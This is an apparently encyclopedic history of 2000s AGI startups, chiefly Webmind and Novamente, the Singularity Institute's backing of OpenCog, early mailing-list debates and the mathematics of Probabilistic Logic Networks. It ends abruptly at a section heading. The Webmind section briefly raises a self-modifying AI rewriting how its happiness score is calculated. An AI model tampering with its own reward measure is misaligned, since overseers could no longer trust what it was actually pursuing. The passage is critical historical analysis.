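# AGI Startups in the 2000s Singularity Movement and the Singularity Institute's Sponsorship of OpenCog

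## The singularity movement around 2000 and its two aims

The singularity movement of the late 1990s and 2000s was a small network of programmers, futurists and entrepreneurs who expected machines to surpass human intelligence within decades and wanted to influence how that happened. They called themselves singularitarians. Some founded companies to build such a machine, while others gathered around the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It is best known for warning that such a machine would probably kill everyone if built without the right precautions.

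In July 2008 the Institute nevertheless backed an attempt to build AGI through OpenCog, an open-source framework for artificial intelligence. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronicle of the organisation, lists two backers for the project, the Institute and Novamente LLC, the company whose code OpenCog started from. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician by training, ran both Novamente and OpenCog. He was also the Institute's Director of Research, although the Institute feared unsafe AI and he meant to build AGI first and work out its safety along the way.

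This is easier to understand from the two sides' positions around 2000 than from their later reputations. At the time, they read the same mailing lists, and the Institute itself planned to build the machine.

### Singularity, self-improvement and hard takeoff

The word "singularity" covered two different ideas, and both appear in the news items on the Foresight Institute's early 2001 page *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. The inventor Ray Kurzweil meant technological change so fast that it makes "a rupture in the fabric of human history". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the Singularity Institute the year before at the age of 20, wrote there that the Institute's long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by building the first AI to exceed human intelligence. Kurzweil's singularity is the sum of exponential trends across many technologies, so nobody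 in particular brings it about, whereas a single team with the right program could bring about Yudkowsky's.

Yudkowsky called the right program a seed AI, meaning a system that understands its own design and can change it. Designing an AI takes intelligence. Suppose people write a program that designs AI about as well as they do, and set it to work on its own code. It produces a somewhat better version of itself. That version is also better at designing AI, so it can find improvements the earlier one would have missed, and it produces a better version again. Singularitarians called this loop recursive self-improvement.

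A hard takeoff is a very fast rise from roughly human to vastly superhuman intelligence, driven by an AI improving itself. Self-improvement alone does not guarantee one. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the whole series fits inside two years, however many redesigns it contains, and almost all of them happen in the final weeks. If instead the easy improvements come first and each redesign takes twice as long as the last, the program finishes only three in ten years. People within the movement's own circle already disagreed about which case was closer to the truth. The economist Robin Hanson debated the question with Yudkowsky in November and December 2008, a few months after OpenCog's launch, and MIRI later published their exchange as a book.

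### AGI and Friendly AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and reason across many domains, as people do, while narrow AI is limited to one. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* gives translation, protein structure prediction and game playing as examples of narrow AI, where a system that does one of these well cannot apply what it has learned to the others.

The origin of the term "AGI" is mildly disputed. The fullest account is Goertzel's 2011 blog post *Who coined the term “AGI”?* In "2002 or so", he and a colleague, Cassio Pennachin, were editing a book on approaches to human-level AI under the working title *Real AI*. Goertzel thought this title too controversial and emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, a researcher who had earlier worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but liked the alternatives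 less, and the book was published under that name in 2005. Some years later, he learned that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the phrase in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks.

Peter Voss, an electronics engineer and serial entrepreneur, has a rival claim. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's biography *Peter Voss*, he coined the term in 2001 "with fellow AI luminaries". Voss moved from South Africa to the United States in 1995 and later founded Adaptive AI, another company that aimed to build general intelligence.

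Gubrud's use is the earliest of the three, though nothing suggests that the others got the phrase from him. On whether Legg or Voss coined it, the surviving emails slightly support Goertzel's version. When Voss (2001) announced his company that December in *Adaptive Intelligence Inc*, he promised a "general intelligence software engine", which is close to the phrase but not the same. Goertzel (2002) was still writing "Real AI" at the end of February in *New Novamente team members sought*. This fits a coinage later in 2002, but several people could already have been trying out the words in conversation, and "fellow AI luminaries" could include Legg.

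The obvious alternative was "strong AI", which Kurzweil used for much the same thing. Goertzel objected that this term implied existing programs were weak, which seemed an unfair description of a chess program like Deep Blue. It also already had a meaning in philosophy, where John Searle had used it for the thesis that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General" appealed because psychologists already spoke of general intelligence, which IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel admitted that the word was an exaggeration, since no real system is good at everything.

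Yudkowsky's term "Friendly AI" means an AI designed so that its goals stay good for people even as it improves itself. It also refers to the research toward such a design. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (June 2001), Yudkowsky distinguished the AI field's aim of understanding intelligence and creating a mind at or above the human level from the question of whether that mind would act benevolently. He wanted to know which features of a mind's architecture would produce benevolence, given that an AI's psychology was likely to differ from a human's. Self-improvement matters to this question because a program that can rewrite its own code can also rewrite the part that holds its goals.

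### The Institute's first plan, and how it changed

Yudkowsky was thinking about an organisation well before he had one. On 1 September 1999, in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked the Extropians, a mailing list of technological optimists, who had founded bodies like the Extropy Institute, where their first funders came from, and how they found volunteers, adding that nobody should take the question as a promise. Four months later, in *The Plan to Singularity*, he laid out the technologies and actions that he thought would lead to the singularity, and proposed an institution to pursue them.

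He founded it in July 2000 with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Atkins. The new institute soon made the plan out of date. In a note he later added to the document, Yudkowsky dropped the idea of starting a whole AI industry. Instead, a private research team would design a seed AI in three stages, and the Institute "does not currently plan to develop via an open-source method". The AI project it sponsored eight years later was open source. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the Institute's stated purpose in its tax filings from 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

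The first aim was to build an AI, and the Institute planned early on for it to be friendly. Over the next few years, Yudkowsky came to think that a superintelligence, however clever, would not necessarily follow human morality by default.

This change can be dated only roughly, to late 2002 or 2003. LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* puts the episode between 2000 and 2003, with the decisive moment in 2003. Yudkowsky wrote about it in September 2008. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he describes looking back in late 2002 at the AI proposals he had made in 1997. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he is less sure, and says he remembers the important events but not their order, "let alone what year". The moment he picks out there is when he first grasped the general notion of an optimization process, which is roughly any process, such as evolution, that steers the world toward some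 outcomes and away from others, whether or not those outcomes are good for people.

After the change, the Institute still officially aimed to build AGI. In May 2007 it rewrote its mission as "developing safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence". Its sponsorship of OpenCog a year later fits that mission much better than it fits the Institute's present reputation. The main disagreement by then was about the order of work. Goertzel and Voss wanted to build a working AGI first and expected to sort out its safety as they went. Yudkowsky wanted the theory of Friendly AI before anyone switched on a seed AI, because after a hard takeoff there might be no chance to correct a mistake.

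### The mailing lists

Both camps grew out of the Extropians list. Its members were transhumanists, who believed that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits, and they liked arguing about the distant future. In September 1998, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) spent two weeks there debating the singularity with Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction writer who had done most to popularise the idea. One of the opening questions was whether humans could understand posthumans at all.

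In April 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) announced in *LIST* a restricted offshoot for people who wanted to bring about the singularity "as fast as possible". He reported that the Extropians had three standing complaints: too little talk about what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many bad posts. He proposed to approve every member himself and to recruit people with money. He thought Singularitarians had more intelligence than money, so he proposed to relax the requirement of dedication for any millionaire who showed a passing interest. His sample topics included business proposals, seed funding and comments on Webmind, Goertzel's AI company at the time. Members were not to discuss whether a future was desirable in principle, and they could raise ethics only briefly, against a specific proposal, which left little room to argue about whether anyone should be building a superhuman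 AI yet.

The argument took place on SL4, a mailing list that opened in February 2000 and was named for "Shock Level Four". Yudkowsky explained in a reply on the Extropians list that his scale of shock levels was meant to measure what no longer shocks a person, so that someone at level two can think about galactic exploration "without turning a hair". Level four covered the most extreme prospects, including superhuman AI. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) described SL4 as a "topic focus" list, not a "free speech" one, moderated to keep discussion off the basics. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a participant's memoir from some twenty years later, describes AGI as the big subject and whether it would be safe by default as a central question. Yudkowsky argued that it was dangerous by default, and the memoirist eventually agreed, though he says others never did.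 He names Goertzel and Hanson among the prominent people of the period but is not certain who was on which list.

The builders also used these lists to look for money and staff. Goertzel's company Webmind, which he had incorporated in August 1997 as Intelligenesis, closed on 2 April 2001 (Goertzel, *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, 2001). By June he was raising funds again. In *Cognitive Bioscience* (2001), he asked Extropians he had met at a conference the week before to invest in a new firm, which would sell software for analysing gene and protein data and use the profits to pay for more ambitious AI. He would consider anything from $1,000 to $1 million, and reckoned that $100,000 would keep six engineers in Brazil at work for six months. Ordinary investors had turned cautious, so he was appealing to people who already believed in the technology. He sent the same business plan to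 SL4.

Voss's announcement that December went to the Extropians too. He wanted partners, investors and programmers, and the programmers needed no AI experience if they were bright and motivated. Two months later Goertzel was recruiting for Novamente on SL4. He claimed to have a design for a seed AI "capable of initiating a hard takeoff", said his team had implemented about a fifth of it, and offered shares because he had no money for salaries. He named Yudkowsky, Voss and Legg as list members "moving in roughly the same direction" whose thinking he respected, though he judged his own project to be well ahead of theirs. So in February 2002 a leading builder still regarded Yudkowsky as another builder. In December 2004, still short of money, Goertzel (2004) posted a fundraising appeal on SL4, complaining that consulting income was far too slow a way to pay for AGI.

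### Who ran the Institute, and when

Yudkowsky was the Institute's thinker, but two other people ran it during the years relevant to OpenCog. Tyler Emerson became executive director in March 2004 and still held the post when the sponsorship began. Michael Vassar, who announced himself as president in February 2009, was in charge when Goertzel's work on OpenCog at the Institute ended. Most of the dates below come from the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Those for the companies and the Singularitarian list come from the writings of Goertzel, Voss and Yudkowsky.

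| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1997 | Goertzel's company Intelligenesis, later Webmind, incorporates |
| April 1999 | Yudkowsky opens the Singularitarian list |
| February 2000 | SL4 begins |
| July 2000 | Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute |
| April 2001 | Webmind closes |
| June 2001 | Yudkowsky publishes *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* |
| December 2001 | Voss announces the company that becomes Adaptive AI |
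| February 2002 | Goertzel recruits for Novamente on SL4 |
| 2002–2003 | Yudkowsky concludes that superintelligence would not be moral by default |
| March 2004 | Emerson becomes executive director |
| February 2005 | The Institute moves from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area |
| May 2006 | The first Singularity Summit, a public conference, takes place at Stanford |
| September 2007 | Goertzel becomes the Institute's Director of Research |
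| July 2008 | OpenCog starts, with support from the Institute and Novamente |
| February 2009 | Vassar announces his presidency |
| 2010 | Goertzel's OpenCog work at the Institute ends |

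## Webmind, 1997 to 2001

Before Novamente, Goertzel spent almost four years on Webmind, a New York company that set out to build a thinking machine and to pay for it by selling simpler software. It grew to about 130 people and closed without having built the machine. Most of the inside story comes from Goertzel, who wrote several long accounts in the weeks around the closure. He was frank about many failures, but he was looking for new investors at the time and so had a reason to present the software as nearly finished.

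### Family money, newspaper readers and venture capital

Goertzel met his business partner, Lisa Pazer, over the internet in late 1996. He was a research fellow in Perth, Australia, and she had recently left a job as a Wall Street market analyst. She had found his fiction online, and an article about the "global brain", a collective intelligence that he expected to emerge from the world's computer networks. He thought that a program able to read and understand the internet could trigger this, and in early 1997 he moved back to the United States to build one with her. The trade journalist John Rogers dates the company from then, although it did not incorporate until August, under the name Intelligenesis.

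Venture capitalists turned the pair down. The first money came from Pazer's family in early 1998, when the company had six co-founders, and was enough for about three months. A friend introduced Goertzel to Tom Petzinger, a *Wall Street Journal* columnist, whose piece on the company attracted wealthy private investors among its readers. Their money kept the company going for another half-year or so. When it ran low, the same friend made a large loan, which lasted until a small Chicago venture firm invested in early 1999. Goertzel recalls that cash more than once reached the bank a couple of hours before the payroll cheques had to go out.

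He thought only a few of these investors understood the software. One partner at the Chicago firm sold it to others as a cocktail-party investment that would make them rich if it worked and otherwise let them say they had been in on "a really interesting swindle".

The next backer was Andy Siciliano, a former head of foreign exchange at the bank UBS, who put in a substantial sum and became chief executive. Intelligenesis had more than 50 staff when it announced his appointment in April 1999 (Intelligenesis, 1999). The total later reached 130, including 60 in Belo Horizonte, Brazil. Cassio Pennachin, then a 21-year-old student, had offered to work there free for a month and ended up running the engineering.

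Only some of these people worked on AI. *Digital Intuition*, a manuscript on the software by Goertzel, Wang and colleagues, puts the number in AI development in March 2001 at roughly 45, with about 30 in Brazil and 14 in New York. *Webmind*, an overview for general readers (Goertzel, 2001), puts the team at 50 at its peak. Goertzel's essay on the collapse gives no total for what the company raised or spent.

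### Selling market predictions

The company had enough money for three months, and Pazer suggested surviving by using parts of the unfinished AI to predict financial markets. As an analyst, she had watched one group of colleagues analyze numbers while another read the news, and she asked Goertzel whether his software could combine the two. He told her this was easy compared with human-level intelligence.

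In early tests, adding news text appeared to greatly improve the system's market predictions. *WebMind*, an undated company paper by Goertzel, reports how often the system correctly predicted the direction of five markets, first from numerical data alone and then with news text added. Accuracy rose from 63.5% to 90% for the Dow Jones index and from 53.7% to 68.2% for US Treasury bond futures, the weakest of the five. The average across all five rose from about 58% to 81%. Rogers reported similar claims, apparently in late 1998, that winning trades had risen from 57% to roughly 84% and profits had risen by between 300% and more than 1,100%. If he was describing the same tests, his profit range was too favorable, because the company's own figures show simulated profits on cocoa rising by only about half.

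All the profits in the paper came from simulated trades over one year. A system that correctly predicted the direction of the Dow nine times in ten would hardly have needed outside investors, so the tests most likely overstated its accuracy. This often happens when developers adjust a trading model until it fits past data, which tells them little about the future. Goertzel knew that potential customers would suspect something like this. He wrote that the business had too many frauds and too many clever people fooling themselves. Even with Siciliano's reputation behind it, the Market Predictor ended up running only a small hedge fund, although Webmind Inc. still claimed in April 2001 that it was making a healthy profit.

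The company then tried sorting messages on financial discussion boards, and later documents in general. The resulting Webmind Classification System could, for example, separate messages optimistic about Microsoft's shares from pessimistic ones. NetCurrents, a monitoring firm, signed up for the technology on 7 June 2000. In the local newspaper article *Artificial IQ*, Sherwood (2000) calls this the company's first commercial partnership. It came nearly three years after incorporation.

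These products also ended up largely separate from the AI they were meant to finance. In 1998 the company assumed it would build them directly on its AI Engine. By 2001 the Market Predictor was a separate, simpler program, and the Classification System mostly used what *Digital Intuition* describes as fairly standard machine-learning methods.

### The psynet model

The AI Engine was based on the "psynet model", which Goertzel had developed in four academic books before he started the company. In this model, a mind is a population of small agents, or "actors", that recognise patterns in the world and in one another. He defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment, so a machine could be intelligent without resembling a person.

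The model starts with actors that can change, create and destroy other actors. When an actor finds a pattern among the others, it can create a new actor to represent that pattern, and other actors can then find patterns in the new one. Actors also pass attention to the actors they are related to. Goertzel took this from the philosopher Charles Peirce, who held that ideas spread and affect other ideas connected with them. In some groups, the actors keep re-creating one another, and according to the theory, these stable groups are what we call thoughts and feelings.

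Over time the groups should settle into two overlapping structures, a hierarchy with general ideas above specific ones and a web of associations. Goertzel compared the result to a library card catalogue that keeps reorganising itself, in which each topic leads to broader, narrower and related topics.

The model includes reasoning because memory is limited. A mind that has watched many birds fly can keep the general pattern "birds fly" and forget most of the individual sightings. Suppose it also knows that flying things can fall. A mind with perfect records could look up a case of a bird falling, but one that has forgotten such cases, or never saw any, has to combine the two general statements to infer that birds can fall. The last component is a set of actors that recognise the whole mind as a pattern, which Goertzel identifies with the self.

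The model is appealing but leaves nearly all of the engineering unspecified. *Digital Intuition* describes it as compatible with a vast number of possible AI systems. The company paper on Webmind had promised customers "a comprehensive mathematical model of the mind as a whole". In April 2001 Goertzel wrote that he had struggled for years, and failed, to turn his ideas into a fully rigorous mathematical theory.

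### From the theory to the AI Engine

Most actors in the software were nodes or links. A node stood for something like a word, a document, a category or a procedure, and a link recorded a relationship between nodes, such as similarity or one thing being a kind of another. By 2001 the software had about 100 types of node and a dozen types of link. Other actors, called wanderers, moved around the network building new links.

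If the engine reads a news story about Microsoft, the Microsoft node becomes more active, and some of that activation spreads along its links to related nodes. The engine scores each node's importance by its activation and recent usefulness, and gives important nodes more processor time. A wanderer might then compare the Microsoft node with another company's node, find that they share many links, and add a link marking them as similar. One process looks for logical relationships among the important nodes, while another merges or splits nodes to create new concepts. The engine eventually deletes unimportant nodes.

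The engine acted by running "schemas", small programs stored as nodes. It was supposed to learn new ones by finding a goal it was failing to meet, taking schemas that had worked for similar goals, and mutating and recombining them. The reasoning process was supposed to help judge the results. This learning was important to the larger plan because Goertzel regarded the whole engine as one very big schema, so learning to improve itself would be the hardest case of schema learning.

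The first version, in 1997, relied more on general self-organisation. Experiments in 1998 convinced the team that a small set of agents would not be enough, and they began adding specialised modules for language, reasoning, numerical data and motivation. Pei Wang, the company's first paid employee, brought much of the reasoning from his own AI system. Yudkowsky, who read about the architecture in March 1999, wrote on the Extropians list that it looked "an awful lot like" his own best idea from two or three years before, and that this was about as complimentary as he got.

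Language was the biggest difficulty. The team first tried to have the engine learn it by extracting patterns from text. This did not work well, so they turned to databases of grammatical rules compiled by linguists, which only partly solved the problem. Karin Verspoor, who directed the language work, told Sherwood in June 2000 that coding knowledge by hand eventually hits a dead end unless the system has the tools to learn on its own.

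The proposed solution was "Baby Webmind", an interface through which people would teach the engine as they teach a child. The engine's world was made up of files and directories, and its teachers could chat with it and press buttons to reward or punish it. After moving files between directories, it might understand by analogy what people mean by moving house. Goertzel acknowledged in April 2001 that this was still a conjecture, because the team had not got that part working.

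### What ran, and when it was supposed to be finished

At the start of 2001 the team completed version 0.5 of the AI Engine, whose core the company had rewritten from scratch in 1999 and 2000. It was the first version to run all the modules together across several machines, and it held millions of nodes and billions of links.

However, the engine was hundreds of times too slow for anyone to teach it seriously. It also had hundreds of interacting parameters, such as how speculative its inferences should be, and it was too slow to run the many experiments needed to find good values for them. Some of its AI processes had never run in realistic situations or in interesting combinations. In practice, the engine contributed by exporting rules about how words and concepts relate, which the search and classification products could use somewhat like a thesaurus.

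The company's promises had meanwhile moved back by years.

| Promise made | What was due | Expected date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparently late 1998 | Webmind ready for commercial use | End of January 1999 | Rogers |
| April 1999 | First release of Webmind 1.0 | End of 1999 | Intelligenesis |
| March 2001 | AI Engine 1.0, able to hold intelligent conversations | Within 1 to 3 years | Goertzel and colleagues |
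| April 2001 | The completed AI Engine | Mid-2002 | Webmind Inc. |
| April 2001 | First complete version, able to converse and learn | Within 9 to 24 months | Goertzel |

"Webmind" was the name of both the commercial software and the thinking machine, so the early promises may have concerned a more modest product than the later ones. Even so, customers heard in 1999 that version 1.0 was months away, and two years later the team had reached version 0.5. The forecasts from spring 2001 also disagree with one another, although Goertzel helped make most of them.

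### Whether money was the obstacle

Webmind failed because a fundraising round fell through, but accounts differ on which one. In the summer of 2000 an overseas media company agreed to invest. After eight months of negotiation it pulled out while arranging the transfer, according to Webmind Inc., which announced that this had made bankruptcy "essentially inevitable". Goertzel writes in his essay that the company then found replacement money among Siciliano's friends, but a large part of it fell through because of a minor scandal in the news about one of the investors.

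By then the technology market had crashed. Many of the internet companies that had wanted Webmind's products were laying off staff, and Webmind had large debts and small revenues. It laid people off in rounds over about a month. The Brazilian engineers, who had heard only vague reports of the trouble, learned by email that that day was everyone's last. Goertzel dates the closure to 2 April in his essay and to late March in *Webmind*. The company expected to file in mid-April for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which an American firm is liquidated.

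Goertzel believed the company would have survived if the last backer had stayed, though he admitted this would not have guaranteed long-term success. He described the thinking machine as three-quarters finished and compared his team to engineers who lose their funding just before putting the nosecone on the first rocket. He also blamed poor marketing and wished he had secured five years of funding at the start, as chip design companies sometimes do.

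The company closed when it did because it ran out of money, but that does not show that a thinking machine was close. The remaining quarter included making the engine several orders of magnitude faster, tuning it, and teaching it, which had barely begun. Nobody knew whether the design would learn, which was the main thing the project had to establish. Goertzel writes that the team had also thought it was "almost there" in 1999, shortly before it had to rewrite the core, and again at the end of 2000, shortly before it found that version 0.5 was too slow.

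He had some evidence on his side. One of the Brazilian engineers had just rewritten the most critical parts of the engine in about 5,000 lines of C, a fast programming language, while the whole system contained more than 750,000 lines of Java. The team's experiments suggested the speed problem was solvable. But schema learning, on which self-improvement depended, seemed to need thousands or even millions of computers working in the background. When critics objected that the necessary hardware did not exist yet, he answered that this complaint "scares me a little bit too".

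Goertzel cited Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to write down common-sense knowledge in formal logic, to show that an AI company can survive slow progress. But he thought Cyc had little to show for its years of funding, so it is equally an example of funding that did not produce general intelligence. Ten months after calling Webmind's engine three-quarters complete, he was recruiting for Novamente with a new design that he estimated was mostly unbuilt.

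### What Goertzel wrote about the dangers

Goertzel expected to start the singularity, but in 2001 he wrote very little about what could go wrong with it. In *Webmind* he predicted that a later version of the system would learn programming, improve its own code and become dramatically more intelligent than people. He thought this hard takeoff would take a few years rather than minutes.

He mentions the possibility of human extinction only when he describes the Singularity Institute, whose aim, he says, is to make the singularity good for humanity "rather than the instantaneous end of humankind". He mentions Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI, but disagrees with him about engineering. He thinks Yudkowsky wants to use self-modification too early, as a way of reaching the first fairly intelligent AI, whereas he would build that AI first and teach it to program afterwards. He does not discuss whether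 his own system would stay friendly. The six common complaints about the project that he answers at the end include that it is too symbolic and has too many parameters, but not that it might be dangerous.

The engine's motivation was the closest thing it had to a safety design. Its main goal was to be happy, and its happiness would rise when its users were happy, when it discovered something interesting, and when somebody pressed the reward button. Goertzel planned to adjust this definition of happiness by hand as the system matured and to automate the adjustment later. He presented it as a way to guide learning and did not ask what would happen if a program that could rewrite itself found an easier way to raise its happiness score, for instance by changing how it calculated the score.

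Others had already raised the general worry with him. In an Extropians exchange from October 2000, *Re: Pointless Re: Eugene's nuclear threat*, a Webmind developer, evidently Goertzel, wrote that his intuition, which he credited partly to his work on Webmind, was that what happens will be good. His critic replied that nobody should rely on intuition in such matters and asked for "cold, hard numbers". Six months later Goertzel was considering finishing the engine in his spare time and releasing it onto the internet "like a Napster with a mind", a reference to the file-sharing program. He didn't make his full case for building first until years later.

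### Where the staff went

The company split up by office. The New Zealand group planned to rebuild and sell its own version of the Classification System, and the market-prediction fund continued with separate backers. One programmer went home to Bulgaria to build a thinking machine alone, expecting to finish in three months. A handful of Americans and more than 30 Brazilians kept working on the AI Engine and the products without pay, and Goertzel and Pennachin went on from that work to Novamente.

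Shane Legg, who suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel, later had more influence on AI than any other former Webmind employee. After Webmind he took a doctorate in Switzerland under the AI theorist Marcus Hutter, and in 2010 he co-founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. The company's *The road to AGI* introduces him as DeepMind's chief scientist and credits him with coining the phrase.

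It would be an exaggeration to call DeepMind a descendant of Webmind. *Digital Intuition* does not list Legg among its eleven contributors, so he was probably not one of the engine's main designers. DeepMind also became known for systems that learn by trial and error, a very different approach from Goertzel's network of specialised agents. The clearest similarity is in how Legg and Goertzel defined intelligence. Legg and Hutter later defined it mathematically as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which is close to the definition Goertzel had used at Webmind.

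## Novamente and Adaptive AI: the companies and their designs

Goertzel and Peter Voss each started a company in 2001 to build general intelligence. Goertzel's was Novamente, where he and Cassio Pennachin continued their work after Webmind's collapse. Voss's was Adaptive AI (a2i2) in Los Angeles. Both men had to raise money years before they could have a general intelligence to sell. They disagreed about how much of a mind programmers should write by hand. Novamente's engineers built in rules of logic from the start, while Voss wanted his system to learn nearly everything, eventually including logic, by interacting with its surroundings.

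### Novamente's business

In June 2001 Goertzel planned to pay for AI research with profits from gene-analysis software, much as Webmind had hoped to pay for it with market predictions. He wrote that with $1 million of investment, the new firm would be profitable within about a year and could take in $20 million to $80 million in 2003. He had also set up a nonprofit, the Real AI Institute, for people who would rather donate, but his first inquiries suggested that a company would be much easier to fund. Profits on that scale evidently never came, since he was still appealing for money on SL4 in December 2004.

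Goertzel also had a scientific reason for choosing biology. A young AI needs plenty of varied data, and he thought a program without robotic senses would struggle to get it from the everyday physical world. Most data about genes and proteins could be understood without human common sense. A few years later he changed his mind and began teaching his system in a simulated everyday world.

Goertzel writes in *Goertzel vs Epstein* (2026) that the financier Jeffrey Epstein, later a convicted sex offender, gave Goertzel's projects about $360,000 over some seventeen years, including about $100,000 for a University of New Mexico fellowship in 2001–2002. Goertzel writes that he regrets taking the money.

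Much of Novamente's income seems to have come from contracts. In September 2008, Conscious Robots' profile *Ben Goertzel* (2008) listed clients including the defence company Northrop Grumman, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the hospital of the National Institutes of Health. By then the company had more than 20 people, headquarters in Silicon Valley and a development office near Washington. In his CV, Goertzel (2021) counts 15 programmers and scientists and two sales and marketing staff, compared with 130 people at Webmind.

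The gene-analysis plan evidently grew into a sister company, Biomind, which licensed software to the CDC and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, according to *Ben Goertzel*, a biography from his time at the Singularity Institute. The same biography describes Novamente as a company making software that answers questions in ordinary language. Goertzel also had a small firm called StockMood, which used AI to predict the mood of the stock market. He closed it when the market crashed in the autumn of 2008, because the mood was clearly going to stay bad for some time.

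The product closest to Goertzel's research was a virtual pet. HowStuffWorks reported that in September 2007, Novamente and the Electric Sheep Company, which made add-ons for virtual worlds, announced plans to put learning animals into online worlds such as Second Life. Owners would type instructions to their pets and teach them tricks using avatars, the characters that represent people in these worlds. Ward's BBC report, *Online worlds to be AI incubators*, said that talking parrots and even babies were to follow. The Escapist reported that Goertzel expected a strong market for clever pets. He also told the blog UgoTrade that a popular pet would help his research by giving his system a huge number of human teachers.

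The launch date for Novamente's virtual pets kept changing. Geoff Duncan, writing for Digital Trends, expected an unveiling at a conference in San José in October 2007. Novamente had a demonstration by March 2008 and planned a release later that year, according to Kurzweil Library's *Virtual pets can learn just like babies* (2008). In his CV of May 2021, Goertzel still describes the pet software as "to be launched in an online children's game in April 2010".

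### How the Cognition Engine stored knowledge

The pets ran on the Novamente Cognition Engine, which the company's programmers wrote in C++ to work across many machines. Like Webmind's engine, it kept its knowledge in a network of nodes and links, which Goertzel now called Atoms. Some nodes stood for things the system had just perceived, such as a particular table. Most nodes did not correspond to any English word.

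In *Virtual Easter Egg Hunting*, a paper from about 2007, Goertzel divides the links into two broad groups. Logical links represent definite claims, such as that cats are animals or that one event implies another. Hebbian links, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, record only that two Atoms have often been useful at the same time. A Hebbian link might connect a ball and a garden because the pet usually needs to think about both when it plays, although neither implies the other.

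Each Atom carries two pairs of numbers. Its truth value gives the probability of a statement and the amount of evidence behind it, and its attention value gives the Atom's importance at the moment and over the long term. The two values are independent, so "Birds fly" may be probable and well supported but of no use to a pet looking for a ball.

The engine stored skills, such as fetching, as small programs in a language called Combo, and it could translate between these programs and the network. Once a skill was expressed as statements, the engine could reason about it, for example about why a trick failed.

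The programmers divided a full system into units for jobs such as language, vision and choosing actions. Each unit had its own store of Atoms and a set of processes, called MindAgents, that took turns working on it. Links could join Atoms on different machines within a unit, but not Atoms in different units. Units had to send each other copies of Atoms instead.

### Reasoning with Probabilistic Logic Networks

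Webmind's reasoning had come largely from Pei Wang's AI system, which does not rest on probability theory. Goertzel's new team replaced it with Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN). *Probabilistic Logic Networks* (Goertzel, Iklé and colleagues, 2008) justifies the change with a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox. Cox set out a few requirements for any sensible measure of plausibility, such as that the plausibility of a statement should determine the plausibility of its opposite. He then showed that any measure meeting these requirements is ordinary probability on a different scale.

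The difficulty is that a mind rarely has all the probabilities it needs. Suppose a system knows how many gulls are birds and how many birds fly, but has never checked how many gulls fly. Probability theory alone does not give the answer, because the flying birds and the gulls might hardly overlap. PLN's deduction rule estimates it from four other shares. Let p be the share of As that are Bs, and q the share of Bs that are Cs. Let b and c be the shares of all things that are Bs and Cs. The estimated share of As that are Cs is then

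pq + (1 − p)(c − bq) / (1 − b).

PLN's authors call these shares strengths. Suppose A implies B with strength 0.8 and B implies C with strength 0.9, while 20% of all things are Bs and 30% are Cs. The rule then gives

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × (0.3 − 0.2 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75.

To see why, suppose there are 1,000 things, of which 100 are As, 200 are Bs and 300 are Cs. If 180 of the Bs are Cs, the other 120 Cs make up 15% of the 800 things that are not Bs. Eighty of the As are Bs. The rule assumes that these are Cs at the same rate as Bs in general, 90%, and that the other 20 As are Cs at the same rate as non-Bs, 15%.

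| Where the As are | Number of As | Share assumed to be Cs | Expected Cs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside B | 80 | 90% | 72 |
| Outside B | 20 | 15% | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 75% | 75 |

Goertzel and colleagues first state the rule in this form, and they prove it in the same form in their Theorem 1. A June 2008 draft also contains a misprinted version, with c − cq in place of c − bq, which would give about 0.73.

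The word "typical" stands in for the rule's main assumption, that A and C are independent both inside and outside B. Once we know whether something is a B, learning that it is an A doesn't change the probability that it is a C. If this assumption is wrong, the estimate can be badly off. In the example, if all 20 of the Bs that are not Cs were As, and none of the As outside B were Cs, only 60 of the 100 As would be Cs. At the other extreme, all 100 could be.

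The gull example favors the rule because gulls fly about as reliably as other birds. If all penguins are birds and 90% of birds fly, the same rule implies that 90% of penguins fly. A system that already has information about the connection between being a penguin and flying can correct for it. Goertzel and colleagues accept that the result will be wrong without that information, and call this unavoidable.

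They do defend the assumption. If every choice of A, B and C that fits the premises is equally likely, the average answer is the one the rule gives. This result holds for sets drawn at random, but people do not form their concepts at random. We have a word for penguins because they differ from other birds in several ways at once. The researchers recognised this problem and developed a second version of the rule for sets with more realistic shapes.

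PLN also records how much evidence each probability is based on. It adapts an idea from the statistician Peter Walley, who represents a probability as a range. The bottom of the range is what the observed frequency would become if the next few observations all contradicted the statement, and the top is what it would become if they all supported it. For example, if nine of ten observed birds flew, allowing for ten more observations gives a range from 9/20 to 19/20, or 45% to 95%. If 900 of 1,000 flew, allowing for ten more gives a range from about 89% to 90%.

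Ranges like these become useless in long arguments because each step combines the worst cases of the steps before it, and the range soon stretches from 0 to 100%. PLN therefore gives each range a confidence level, for example 90%, that the estimate will fall inside it once more evidence arrives. Accepting a small chance of being wrong keeps the range narrow enough to use.

The authors wanted PLN to cope with billions of premises. In 2008 they described its practical application as "still at an early stage".

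### Learning programs and allocating attention

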